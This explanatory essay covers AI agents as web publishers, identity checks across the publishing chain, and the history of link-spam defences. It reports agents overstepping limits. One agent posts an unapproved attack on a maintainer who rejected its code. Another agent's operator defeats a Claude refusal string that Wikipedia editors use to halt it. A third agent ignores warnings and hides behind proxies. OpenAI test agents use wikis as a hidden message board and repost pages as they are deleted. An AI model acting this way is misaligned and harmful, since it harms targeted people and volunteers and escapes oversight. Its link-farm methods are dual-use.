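# AI agents as web publishers: lessons from link spam and content farms

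## How pages on the open web get found, copied and paid for

The open web is the part of the internet that anyone can read without logging in and can add to for a few dollars. Some people have long used that freedom to manipulate search results. They built link farms, which are groups of pages that exist to raise another page's search ranking, and content farms, which are businesses that produce cheap articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines and sell advertising beside the articles.

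AI removes most of the labour from this. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it writes by doing so repeatedly. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using software tools such as a browser or a publishing account. An agent told to run a profitable site about kitchen appliances can pick topics, write and post articles, see which ones draw visitors and write more of those. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it running and could stop it. Readers usually cannot tell who the operator is or whether an agent is involved.

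One response to abuse by AI agents is to make them identify themselves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes that agents tell each website they contact who they are and which human they act for. The central question is whether such requirements would reduce abuse or only move it to other sites, methods and identities.

Five parties involved in publishing a page and earning money from it are well placed to check who the publisher is: the registrar that sells the site's name, the host that stores its pages, the platform that grants an account on someone else's site, the advertising company that pays out the earnings, and the model provider whose AI writes the text. To show what each of them asks today, this section follows an example page of advice on descaling kettles, on a site that did not exist last week.

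### A name and a place to keep the page

The site first needs a domain name, the address that readers type. The operator buys one from a registrar, a company that sells names under contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) sets the minimum checks for names under generic endings such as .com (country endings such as .uk have their own rules). Within fifteen days of the sale, the registrar must confirm that the buyer has filled in the contact fields in the proper format. Where feasible, it must also confirm that the street exists in the city and that the city matches the postal code. The buyer must also return a code sent to either an email address or a telephone number. If the buyer doesn't respond, the registrar must verify the details by hand or suspend the name.

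That procedure doesn't require an identity document. Someone could pass with an invented name, someone else's street address and a free email account. The check can also come two weeks after the site has opened. Once a registrar has verified a set of contact details, it doesn't have to verify them again unless it has reason to doubt them, so someone who buys five hundred names with the same details may have to respond to only one verification code. Outsiders see even less, because ICANN policy requires registrars to redact personal data in the public lookup service.

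The next company involved is the host, whose computers store the page and send it to readers. Hosts are well placed to know their customers, since they take the payments and hold everything the customers publish. But agents are becoming able to sign up for hosting themselves. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts sites, sells domain names and carries a good part of the web's traffic, announced that agents could now open an account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and put a site online. A human must accept the terms of service and may have to approve some steps, such as adding a payment card, but the agent does the rest.

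In this arrangement, Stripe, a payments company, checks the user's identity. The user logs in to Stripe, Stripe vouches for the user, and Cloudflare then opens an account. Any other platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place. The host then knows only as much about its customer as that platform does, which for some platforms may be only an email address. Stripe also limits an agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider, unless the user raises the limit. The limit is there to protect the user's money, but it also slows down anyone buying domains by the hundred.

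The operator could skip both steps and post the kettle advice on a blogging service, a forum or a question-and-answer site, which would require an account. Sign-up requirements vary a lot, but platforms usually ask for at least a working email address, and some want a phone number too. Many add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Bandara and colleagues describe this as using a human biological ability as the credential. The weakness is that the puzzle tests whether a person is present but doesn't identify them, so someone can solve it once and hand the account to an agent.

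### Crawling, ranking and retrieval

The kettle page is now public, but nobody has found it yet. The web has no central registry of pages, as Google explains in its guide for site owners, so search engines look for pages using crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically and follow their links to others. A site owner can also submit a list of pages, but crawlers find the vast majority of the pages Google shows without a submission.

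Once the crawler has copied the page, Google analyses the text and groups the page with others that have similar content. It picks the most representative page in the group and may store the result in its index, a very large database. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors. Google does not promise that a page will get through any of these stages, and it does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. An operator who wants a better position has to earn it or fake the signals Google uses for ranking, and link farms grew out of attempts to fake them.

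Google describes no step in this process where publishers prove who they are. It judges their pages instead. According to Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results*, its systems find 40 billion spammy pages every day. Automated detection handles most spam, and a review team handles the rest. The 40 billion figure is hard to interpret because it covers only the spam Google catches, and Google gives no estimate of how much it misses.

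AI assistants reach the page in a similar way. When someone asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle, it may fetch a few pages and compose an answer from them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one crawler to find pages for search answers and another to collect text that may be used to train its models. A third program visits a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. Site owners can allow or block each of the first two separately through robots.txt, a plain text file of instructions to crawlers. Those instructions may not apply to the third program, because a person prompted the visit.

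OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use so that sites can recognise them, but it sets out no equivalent procedure for a site to show who runs it.

### Who pays for the visit

The usual way to earn money from a page that ranks well enough to draw readers is programmatic advertising, the automated sale of advertising space, often through an auction that runs while the page loads. The site owner adds code from an advertising company, advertisers' software bids to show each visitor an advertisement, and the advertising company passes a share of the winning bid to the site. The advertiser is mostly buying an audience and may never look at the sites where its advertisements appear. A low-end site may earn a fraction of a cent per visit.

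The advertising payee is the strictest of the five checkpoints because that money has to go to somebody. AdSense is Google's advertising programme for website owners. Under Google's *Use online verification to verify your identity in AdSense*, an owner in an eligible country submits a government-issued photo ID and a face scan, typically once earnings reach $10. Owners can instead use an ID and a code sent by post, which takes two to four weeks. Those who have not finished after 45 days lose the advertisements. The posted code also confirms where the payee lives. According to Google's *Address verification (PIN) overview*, the company sends six digits to the payment address and pays nothing until the owner enters them, though owners in some places can skip this step if they have already passed the online check. The rules are tighter for certain publishers whose advertising space another firm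 manages. According to Google's *Verify your address*, they get no programmatic advertisements until verification is complete.

For an ordinary AdSense account, the identity check comes late. At half a cent per visit, a site needs 2,000 visits to reach $10, and it can then show advertisements for another six weeks. A passport also identifies only the person who collects the money, who may not be the person running the agent. Most importantly, the check doesn't apply to the many people who publish pages without selling advertising, whether to sell their own product, raise another site's ranking or influence what AI assistants say.

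AI assistants are reducing the number of visits that web pages receive. Bandara and colleagues point out that search crawlers copied pages but sent readers back, whereas an agent often finishes the task without any person seeing the source. They cite a Cloudflare measurement from mid-2025, in which the crawler of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, copied 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site. Fewer visits per page hurt every publisher that relies on advertising, especially those whose pages cost a lot to write.

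### From the archive into a model

The kettle page can also be put to use without anyone reading it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, crawls the web and gives the copies away, and AI developers have long used its archive as raw material for training language models. The October 2026 edition holds 2.16 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August crawl copied 2.14 billion pages in two weeks from 33.1 million registered domains, or about 65 pages per domain on average. Common Crawl had never before visited some 0.7 billion of the addresses, around a third. So a young site has a fair chance of being included, although the low average suggests that the crawler takes only a sample of many large sites.

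Site owners can use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl's crawler out, but they don't have to prove who they are to have their pages included. Developers filter the archive by text and web address before they train on it, also without requiring proof of identity. Common Crawl has told businesses that a place in AI training data now matters as much as search rankings once did. If that's right, businesses can benefit from publishing some pages that no human will ever open.

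The companies that train models on such text also sell access to the models, so they have the last chance to check customers' identities. A provider could in principle know who is ordering ten thousand articles, but in practice the checks are selective. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company "may ask" for business documents, a personal ID or both before it gives a customer access to certain products or models. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail verification keep whatever access they already had.

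Anthropic may also require users to show a photo ID and take a live selfie to access certain capabilities, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Persona, the verification firm that also runs the AdSense face scan, holds the images, and Anthropic looks at the records only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Requests for household advice are so ordinary that they seem unlikely to trigger either check. An operator can also avoid model providers' ID checks by downloading an open model and running it on rented or private machines.

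### What cheap writing does to the margin

A page's margin is its lifetime visits times the income per visit, minus the cost of making it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The example page gets 40 visits in total and earns half a cent from each.

| | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the page | $25.00 | $0.05 |
| Income from 40 visits | $0.20 | $0.20 |
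| Margin | −$24.80 | +$0.15 |
| Visits needed to break even | 5,000 | 10 |

A business that uses human writers has to choose topics that thousands of people will look up, and it has to rank well for them, but almost any page written by a model covers its cost. At a profit of fifteen cents each, 10,000 model-written pages earn $1,500, while 10,000 pages by human writers would lose $248,000. Quality hardly matters as long as a search engine or an assistant sends a few people to each page. The operator's best strategy is then to publish as much as possible and let most of it fail.

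The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much an identity check would deter an operator. Suppose the operator pays $100 to use a real person's documents to pass the check. At fifteen cents a page, the operator needs 667 pages to earn that back. If a search engine drops the site after 200 pages, the operator has earned $30, lost $70, and must buy another identity to start again. If the site lasts for 10,000 pages, the $100 is a small share of the $1,500 it earns. And if another host, platform or advertising network doesn't check identity, the operator can publish there and avoid the expense.

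## When an AI agent is the publisher

The operator of the kettle site could fill it with pages in several ways that would look the same to a reader. These methods differ in who chooses each page's topic, who approves the page before it is published, and who can stop the publishing. An agent publisher is an agent that decides what goes on the public web without anyone approving each item.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the topic | Who approves each item | Who can stop it |
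|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | A person | The same person | The same person, by not posting |
| Scripted pipeline | A person, in advance | Nobody | Whoever runs the script |
| Agent publisher | The agent, within the operator's goal | Nobody | The operator |
| Person posing as an agent | A person | The same person | The same person |

Someone who asks a chatbot for 800 words on limescale, reads them and posts them is using a writing assistant, and is still the publisher in the ordinary sense even if the chatbot wrote every word. A scripted pipeline works through a list of topics, sends each one to a language model and posts whatever comes back. Nobody reads the pages before they are posted, but a person wrote the list, so a pipeline for a kettle advice site should stick to kettles. An agent told to build an audience for the same site could choose to review a rival's kettles, or attack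 the rival by name.

Real arrangements often fall between the rows. An operator may leave the topics to the agent and skim the posts each morning, or approve the first fifty posts and then stop checking. Sites, hosts and model providers can also step in, though usually only within their own service. Four cases from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell from outside which row applies.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

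Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post about him (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and appeared under the name MJ Rathbun. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

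The project had an ordinary reason to refuse the code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new contributions, to limit the load on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

Nobody knew at first whether a person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. That pattern makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but someone could still have sent the agent a one-line instruction to retaliate.

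The operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a computer's tools and accounts with little supervision. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them, and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of messages from the agent. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

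The operator also shared the file that sets the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls a soul document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the document was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to bypass its safety training, and this file contained none.

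Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one. These estimates come from one well-informed person who was also the target. They depend on an account that nobody can check, since the only logs available are GitHub's and the operator could have made up the soul document. Still, the agent's later apology and the operator's decision to come forward fit the first scenario better than a planned prank.

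On the most likely reading, MJ Rathbun was an agent publisher that chose its own subject and posted without anyone's approval. The one person who could have switched it off left it running for six more days. Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy matters little to the rest of us, because either way personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace. A commenter on his blog objected that it matters a great deal, since people who order an attack can pass it off as an innocent malfunction. The degree of autonomy does matter for choosing a remedy. If a person ordered the attack, they used a new tool to harass someone, and the existing rules on harassment are a reasonable place to start. An operator who merely stopped monitoring the agent has broken no such rule, unless somebody imposes a duty to supervise.

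The attack also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that the post did some damage before he could answer it.

The checkpoints described earlier would have been hard to apply here. No one has reported that the blog earned advertising income, so there may have been no payee to check. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full view of what the agent was doing. Shambaugh had called for rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. The operator finally came forward in a post on the agent's blog, which showed control of the site but didn't reveal a name.

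### TomWikiAssist and Wikipedia

A month later, Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with an agent whose operator they could name. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an account of that name began editing in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw, and added a notice saying so to its user page. An editor then blocked it for running an unapproved bot.

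According to *The Interrogation* (2026), on the agent's blog, the operator, Bryan, set a general direction, while the agent picked the articles and published its edits without review. This account closely matches the definition of an agent publisher, but an agent's account of itself is weak evidence. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes the agent's claim that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, whereas by The Wikipedian's dates it had been active for six days at most.

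Bryan Jacobs, the agent's operator and the chief technology officer of a financial technology firm, told the news site 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. He also conceded that he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience there. So the agent may have chosen its Wikipedia articles itself but written its complaint about the block at his prompting. It makes more sense to apply the definition to each item than to the agent as a whole.

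Jacobs also seems to have been more involved than the word "autonomous" suggests. Editors had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude models, and the agent fell silent. About a week later, an editor tried the string again and it had no effect. The editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. The operator could have kept the agent off Wikipedia, but had apparently made it harder for others to stop.

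By then the agent could edit only its own discussion page. It posted a complaint there that editors had harassed it, and an administrator took away that access too. Jacobs called the block an "overreaction". Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy lists Bill Adair's interview with the agent's creator under the headline "I was surprised how upset some people got".

Much of the editors' trouble came from rules that assumed either a person or an obvious bot. Some argued that the rule against bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Others answered that an agent can edit at a human pace, so speed and volume no longer identify it. One editor thought it made no practical difference whether the agent was real, since Wikipedia would respond the same way to a human pretending to be one. That seems right for deciding whether to remove a bad article, but it is less helpful for working out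 whom to contact or how to prevent the next one.

On 20 March, English-language Wikipedia adopted a broader rule that bans using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to help with translation. The rule depends on how the text was produced, so it applies equally to an agent and to a person pasting from a chatbot. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, told Gizmodo that volunteers made the decision. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, expressed a similar view in June, saying that invented facts had become less common in newer models but remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

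A ban works only if someone notices when it is broken. TomWikiAssist admitted to being an AI agent as soon as editors asked. On 19 March, the day before the new rule, administrators discussed a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made machine-written edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from household internet connections. It stopped and editors blocked it, but nobody seems to have learned who ran it.

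### Where a blocked agent can still publish

Both agents lost access to someone else's project and kept publishing elsewhere. Matplotlib would not accept MJ Rathbun's code without a human in the loop, but the agent used GitHub's ordinary command-line tools to post an attack on the maintainer to its own website. After Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, the agent's account of events appeared on a blog, also hosted by GitHub, and on a social network for agents.

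The platforms differ on when they want a human involved. Matplotlib wants one involved in each contribution. Wikipedia's bot rules require approval of the bot, which can then make many edits. Cloudflare's procedure for agents needs a person only at sign-up and perhaps for payment. An operator who completes those steps has approved an account but may never see the pages the agent publishes.

There is a decent case for letting agents publish without approval of each item. A small business that uses an agent to update its opening hours doesn't want to confirm every change, and if its host required this, the owner would probably click "approve" without much thought. Approving each item makes more sense where volunteers have to clean up the mistakes, as on Wikipedia, than on a site where mistakes mostly hurt the operator. The problem with MJ Rathbun's blog was that it hurt Shambaugh instead.

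### Moltbook and people posing as agents

TomWikiAssist posted on Moltbook, a social network billed as a place for AI agents to talk to each other, which Meta has since bought. Because agents are the site's attraction, people have a reason to pose as them, whereas the usual problem on other sites is machines posing as people.

Many people apparently posed as AI agents. 404 Media found a huge amount of "clearly human activity" passed off as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity, but he cautions that this figure may mix people who typed the posts themselves with people who told their agents what to post. These are different arrangements in the table above. People who type a post and sign it with an agent's name are impostors, while those who choose the topic and let the agent write are using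 it as a writing assistant that has its own account.

Even the posts that agents wrote by themselves are poor evidence of their intentions. Willison thought that the bots discussing consciousness and rebellion on Moltbook were playing out science fiction from their training data, though some observers took these posts as a sign that the machines were conspiring. He described most of the site's content as "complete slop".

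Moltbook shows that an account's claim to be an agent needs checking as much as a claim to be human. The number of registered agents isn't the number of agents that choose what to publish, and it is an even less reliable measure of the number of operators, since one person can run many accounts. Shambaugh's estimate of a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent in his own case rests partly on this precedent.

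### The wiki incident

The agents in the largest of the four cases did not appear to be writing for human readers. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used open wikis, which anyone can edit, as a message board. While working on timed research questions, they posted answers and source links for one another. tbreak (2026), a technology site, notes that the agents were not meant to write on the public internet.

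Most of the activity took place on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. (It is unrelated to German Wikipedia.) The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. Activity rose sharply in June. A moderator noticed and began deleting pages, and the agents responded by putting up backup pages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, and their pattern resembled a person's browsing. The editing stopped the next day.

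News reports give different durations for the incident. TechSpot reports six weeks, which is the time from the first attempt to the last edits. Successful editing lasted just over four weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives roughly two months, which looks like a loose rounding.

The counts of edits also differ, but they are consistent. The Nightingale Collective, the group of independent researchers who uncovered the episode in late August, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They found about 18,000 posts in all, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEwiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. Nolan's article and others report "more than 15,000" edits, which is a lower bound for DSEwiki alone.

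The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five posts per name. The agents chose the names themselves, and about half referred to OpenAI, as in "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI turned out to be the right company, but anyone could have typed those names, so a moderator who saw "OpenAIResearcher" in June could reasonably have taken it for a prank.

Outsiders therefore had to infer who ran the agents from several weak clues. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with many customers that OpenAI sometimes uses. The names were suggestive but easy to fake. The strongest clue was that four weeks of editing ended within a day of visits from OpenAI's network, which was unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

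The Nightingale report came out on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The company called it the "wiki incident" and admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites", according to NDTV. It classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had acted against its developers' intentions. It had treated such behaviour as a subject for research papers rather than a security breach to disclose at once. In the statement quoted in CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework for reporting such cases. It did not say when it had learned of the edits. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

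Investigators found more sites within days. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). A volunteer group called Swarmchasers counted at least 14. These lists probably overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the spread. The investigators matched usernames, repeated phrases and network addresses, but the evidence was often weak. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that most finds were a handful of posts and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to any company.

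The owners of larger sites could search their own records. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits to its wikis by AI agents. Even with its own records, it wrote only that it "believed" the agents were OpenAI's. Muncaster (2026) also covers the announcement in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*. The edits were on pages that general readers don't see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation also reported that agents had tried and failed to exploit its note-taking tool, and that their heavy traffic might have contributed to an outage of one service in May. It found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

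These agents meet the definition of an agent publisher because they chose what to post, nobody approved it, and the pages were open to anyone, although their audience was other agents. Reuters judged the behaviour closer in some respects to spam than to hacking, and the moderator's work was much like clearing up after a spammer. The moderator could delete pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from making more.

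### Motive and remedy

The kettle site exists to make money, which gives a search engine or an advertising company some power over it. If its pages stop earning, the operator has no reason to keep paying for them. Search engines and advertising companies have no such power in any of the four cases. The closest sign of a profit motive is a cryptocurrency named after MJ Rathbun, which appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread. Shambaugh suspects it was created by opportunists who had nothing to do with the agent.

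TomWikiAssist was carrying out a task for its operator, Jacobs, who wanted more articles on Wikipedia. Losing search traffic or advertising would not have changed that. A clear rule, a way to ask permission and a person to contact are more promising than such penalties, at least for operators willing to give their names. These measures would do little about an account like HermeneuticMind, which had already ignored warnings, so Wikipedia also needs editors who can recognise machine-written text and block the accounts that post it.

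In the wiki incident the operator didn't want the posts either. A fine or a ban would not deter the agents, although it might persuade the company to watch them more closely. In June the moderator had no way to confirm whose agents they were and tell that company to stop them. If the researchers are right about why the editing ended, OpenAI stopped it about a day after its staff looked at the site. A verified contact might have saved the moderator weeks of deleting pages. It would have helped Shambaugh less, because MJ Rathbun's operator was already getting reports from the agent and telling it to handle the replies itself.

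## Link farms and the defences against bought links

The operator of the kettle site could try to raise its search ranking with fake links. People have been doing that for more than 25 years, so we can see which defences worked and how spammers responded.

### PageRank

Google's founders published PageRank in 1999. It scores a page by the links pointing to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and each page divides its weight equally among all its links. A link from a national newspaper therefore counts for more than one from an unknown blog, and a page with two links passes on more through each than a similar page with two hundred.

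The calculation can be pictured as a reader clicking at random. On each page, the reader follows one of the links with probability c, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is roughly the share of time the reader spends there. Researchers usually set c to 0.85. If the web has N pages, the random jumps alone give every page a score of (1 − c)/N, or 0.15/N, even if nobody links to it.

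PageRank gives every page a minimum score, so each new page gives its maker a small vote. The calculation doesn't limit how many pages one person can make, which lets people manufacture votes. They can also trade them, and Google says spammers began paying each other for links after the PageRank paper came out.

### What a thousand pages are worth

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out exactly how best to arrange a link farm. The spammer makes supporting pages that link only to the target page, and the target links back to them, which keeps the ranking score it passes on inside the farm.

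Let p be the target's score, b the score of each supporting page, and L the score that reaches the target through links from outside the farm, after damping. Each supporting page gets an equal share of what the target passes on, plus the minimum:

b = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

The target gets the outside score, everything the k supporting pages pass on, and the minimum:

p = L + ckb + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

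p = L + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N

Moving c²p to the left and dividing by 1 − c², which is the same as (1 − c)(1 + c), gives the target's score:

p = L/(1 − c²) + (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

This agrees with the paper's first theorem, which writes the outside score before damping as λ, so that L = cλ.

With c = 0.85, a thousand supporting pages and no outside links, the score is 851/(1.85N), or about 460/N. A page nobody links to scores 0.15/N, about 3,000 times less. Each extra supporting page adds another 0.46/N, however many there already are.

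Spammers can do better by cooperating. Suppose two spammers each have a thousand supporting pages. If they link their two targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N without either spammer adding a page.

A single good link from outside the farm can raise the target's score as much as the whole farm does. If a page with a score of 1,500/N has ten links and one of them points to the target, that link adds 459/N to the target's score, almost exactly what the farm's thousand pages add. So a spammer can either make many worthless pages or get one link onto a page that other people value.

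Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that the time a farm takes and the price of its domains, hosting and hardware would limit its size. At the invented prices used earlier for the kettle site, a thousand pages cost $25,000 from human writers and $50 from a language model. The comparison exaggerates the change, because spammers were already generating farms with software in 2005. But many pages in those farms had exactly the same number of links, and researchers found them by looking for that regularity. An agent could give each of a thousand pages its own subject, layout and style for about $50. It would still have to buy domains to make the pages look as though they had different owners.

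The formula covers only PageRank, which in 2016 Google still named as one of the hundreds of factors in its ranking.

### TrustRank and the market for good links

One defence is to stop giving every page a baseline score. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) changed the PageRank calculation so that the random jumps lead only to a small set of sites that a person has checked. Trust then spreads from those sites through links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Each site passes on 85% of its trust, split evenly among the sites it links to.

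The k term disappears from the formula above, leaving only L/(1 − c²), where L is now trust arriving from outside the farm. A farm with no outside links therefore scores zero, however many pages it has. This is the most direct defence against an agent that can make unlimited pages.

To choose the seeds, the researchers first looked for sites from which a reader could reach much of the web by following links. They took the top 25,000, dropped those not listed in any major web directory, and examined the best 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178, each of which had to be free of spam and controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a university, company or government body. TrustRank therefore relied on identity checks, but required them only for the seed sites.

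The team tested the method on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled by August 2003. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total PageRank, and inspected a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample from the second-highest group was spam. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

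TrustRank gave a trust score of zero to more than 13 million sites that had no incoming links, whether they were good or bad. An honest new kettle site with no links would have scored zero too. The results also come from a single snapshot, taken before any spammer had a reason to work around TrustRank, and one of the authors judged which sites were spam.

The paper describes two ways around the defence. Spammers could post links on a trusted site's message board, or build a "honey pot", a useful page that attracts honest links and secretly passes their credit on to spam. Writing useful pages used to take work, so agents probably make honey pots easier to build too.

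Paying the owner of a trusted site for a link is even simpler. Sape, a Russian marketplace founded in 2007, rents out links by the week or month. When BuzzFeed News investigated it, Sape listed more than 8,000 English-language sites, and prices ranged from less than a cent to about $17.70, depending on the site's search ranking.

### Nofollow and comment spam

Spammers could also get links for free by posting them in blog comments. They filled comments with links to sites such as discount pharmacies, which gained some of the blog's standing with search engines. In January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced nofollow, a tag in a link's code that tells search engines to give the link no credit. Yahoo and MSN Search backed it. Blogging software such as WordPress and LiveJournal could add the tag to every link a visitor posted, so most bloggers didn't have to do anything.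 PhpWiki, a program for running wikis, soon adopted the tag too.

The tag removed the reward for spam without making it any harder to post. In *rel=“nofollow”*, Willison (2005) hoped the tag would curb spam if the main blog and wiki programs adopted it. But he also reported the programmer Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on, on the off chance of hitting an undefended site.

Pilgrim seems to have been right. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog for site owners, where most comments had been off-topic or spam. More than a decade after the tag appeared, *Purchased Fame* (Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2019) noted that sites suffering from comment abuse still had very large numbers of nofollow links. Spammers' software can post another comment with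 almost no effort, so it isn't worth checking first whether the link will count. These reports don't show how much worse the spam would have been without nofollow, but the tag probably protected search results more than it helped moderators.

Google also wanted site owners to put the tag on links they had sold. Bloggers benefit from tagging spam that strangers post, but link sellers have a reason to leave the tag off, because it removes the credit the buyer is paying for. Any scheme in which agents label themselves would have the same problem, since those with the most to hide have the most reason to omit the label.

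In 2019 Google began to treat the tag as a hint instead of ignoring all tagged links. Google (2019) explained that the words in a link help describe the page it points to, and that seeing all the links helps it recognise unnatural patterns. It added separate tags for paid links and for links posted by users, and said that in most cases it would still not count tagged links for ranking.

Spammers who wanted an untagged link on a trusted site without paying its owner could hack the site. A link hidden in a ten-year-old article looks to a search engine like the author's own choice. A lifestyle blogger in North Carolina found that an intruder had added text and links to 500 of her roughly 2,000 posts. BuzzFeed News obtained lists of more than 20,000 sites on which sellers allegedly offered to place links. It contacted a sample from one list, and more than a fifth of those it reached said their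 sites had been hacked. Sape told BuzzFeed News that it did not welcome hacked sites and that it blocked the accounts of confirmed hackers.

### Penguin: from punishing links to ignoring them

In April 2012 Google acted against the sites that benefited from bought links. Its Penguin update lowered the ranking of sites that it believed were breaking its rules, including ones with unnatural links. Google (2012) estimated that an ordinary user might notice the change in 3.1% of English-language searches, and in 5% of Polish ones because spam was heavier in Polish. *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013) reports that a second version in May 2013 noticeably affected another 2.3% of searches in US English.

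A penalty makes buying links riskier, since the buyer's site can lose visitors it already had. But an operator with a disposable site has little to lose, and anyone can buy bad links for a competitor's site to get it penalised. Van Goethem and colleagues point out this second problem, having seen two of their own test sites fall in Google's results after a link purchase.

At first, Google refreshed Penguin's list of affected sites only periodically, so an owner who had cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh. In September 2016, Google began updating the data continuously. Illyes (2016) explained in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* that Penguin would from then on discount the spam itself instead of lowering the whole site's ranking.

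Google took the same approach further in December 2022, when it announced that SpamBrain, its AI spam filter, could now detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that it would cancel the credit from such links (Google, 2022). Some blatantly spammy links had apparently been working until then. Search Engine Roundtable (2022), a trade news site, reported that the search consultant Glenn Gabe saw sites with such links drop within days, and wondered whether Google had really been counting them.

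### Private networks that look like ordinary blogs

Link sellers responded to better detection by disguising their farms. A private blog network is a set of sites under one owner that pose as unrelated blogs. The owner typically buys domains that previous owners have let expire, because other sites still link to them. The old links supply the outside score L that a new farm lacks. Each customer gets a blog post of a few hundred words with a link in the middle.

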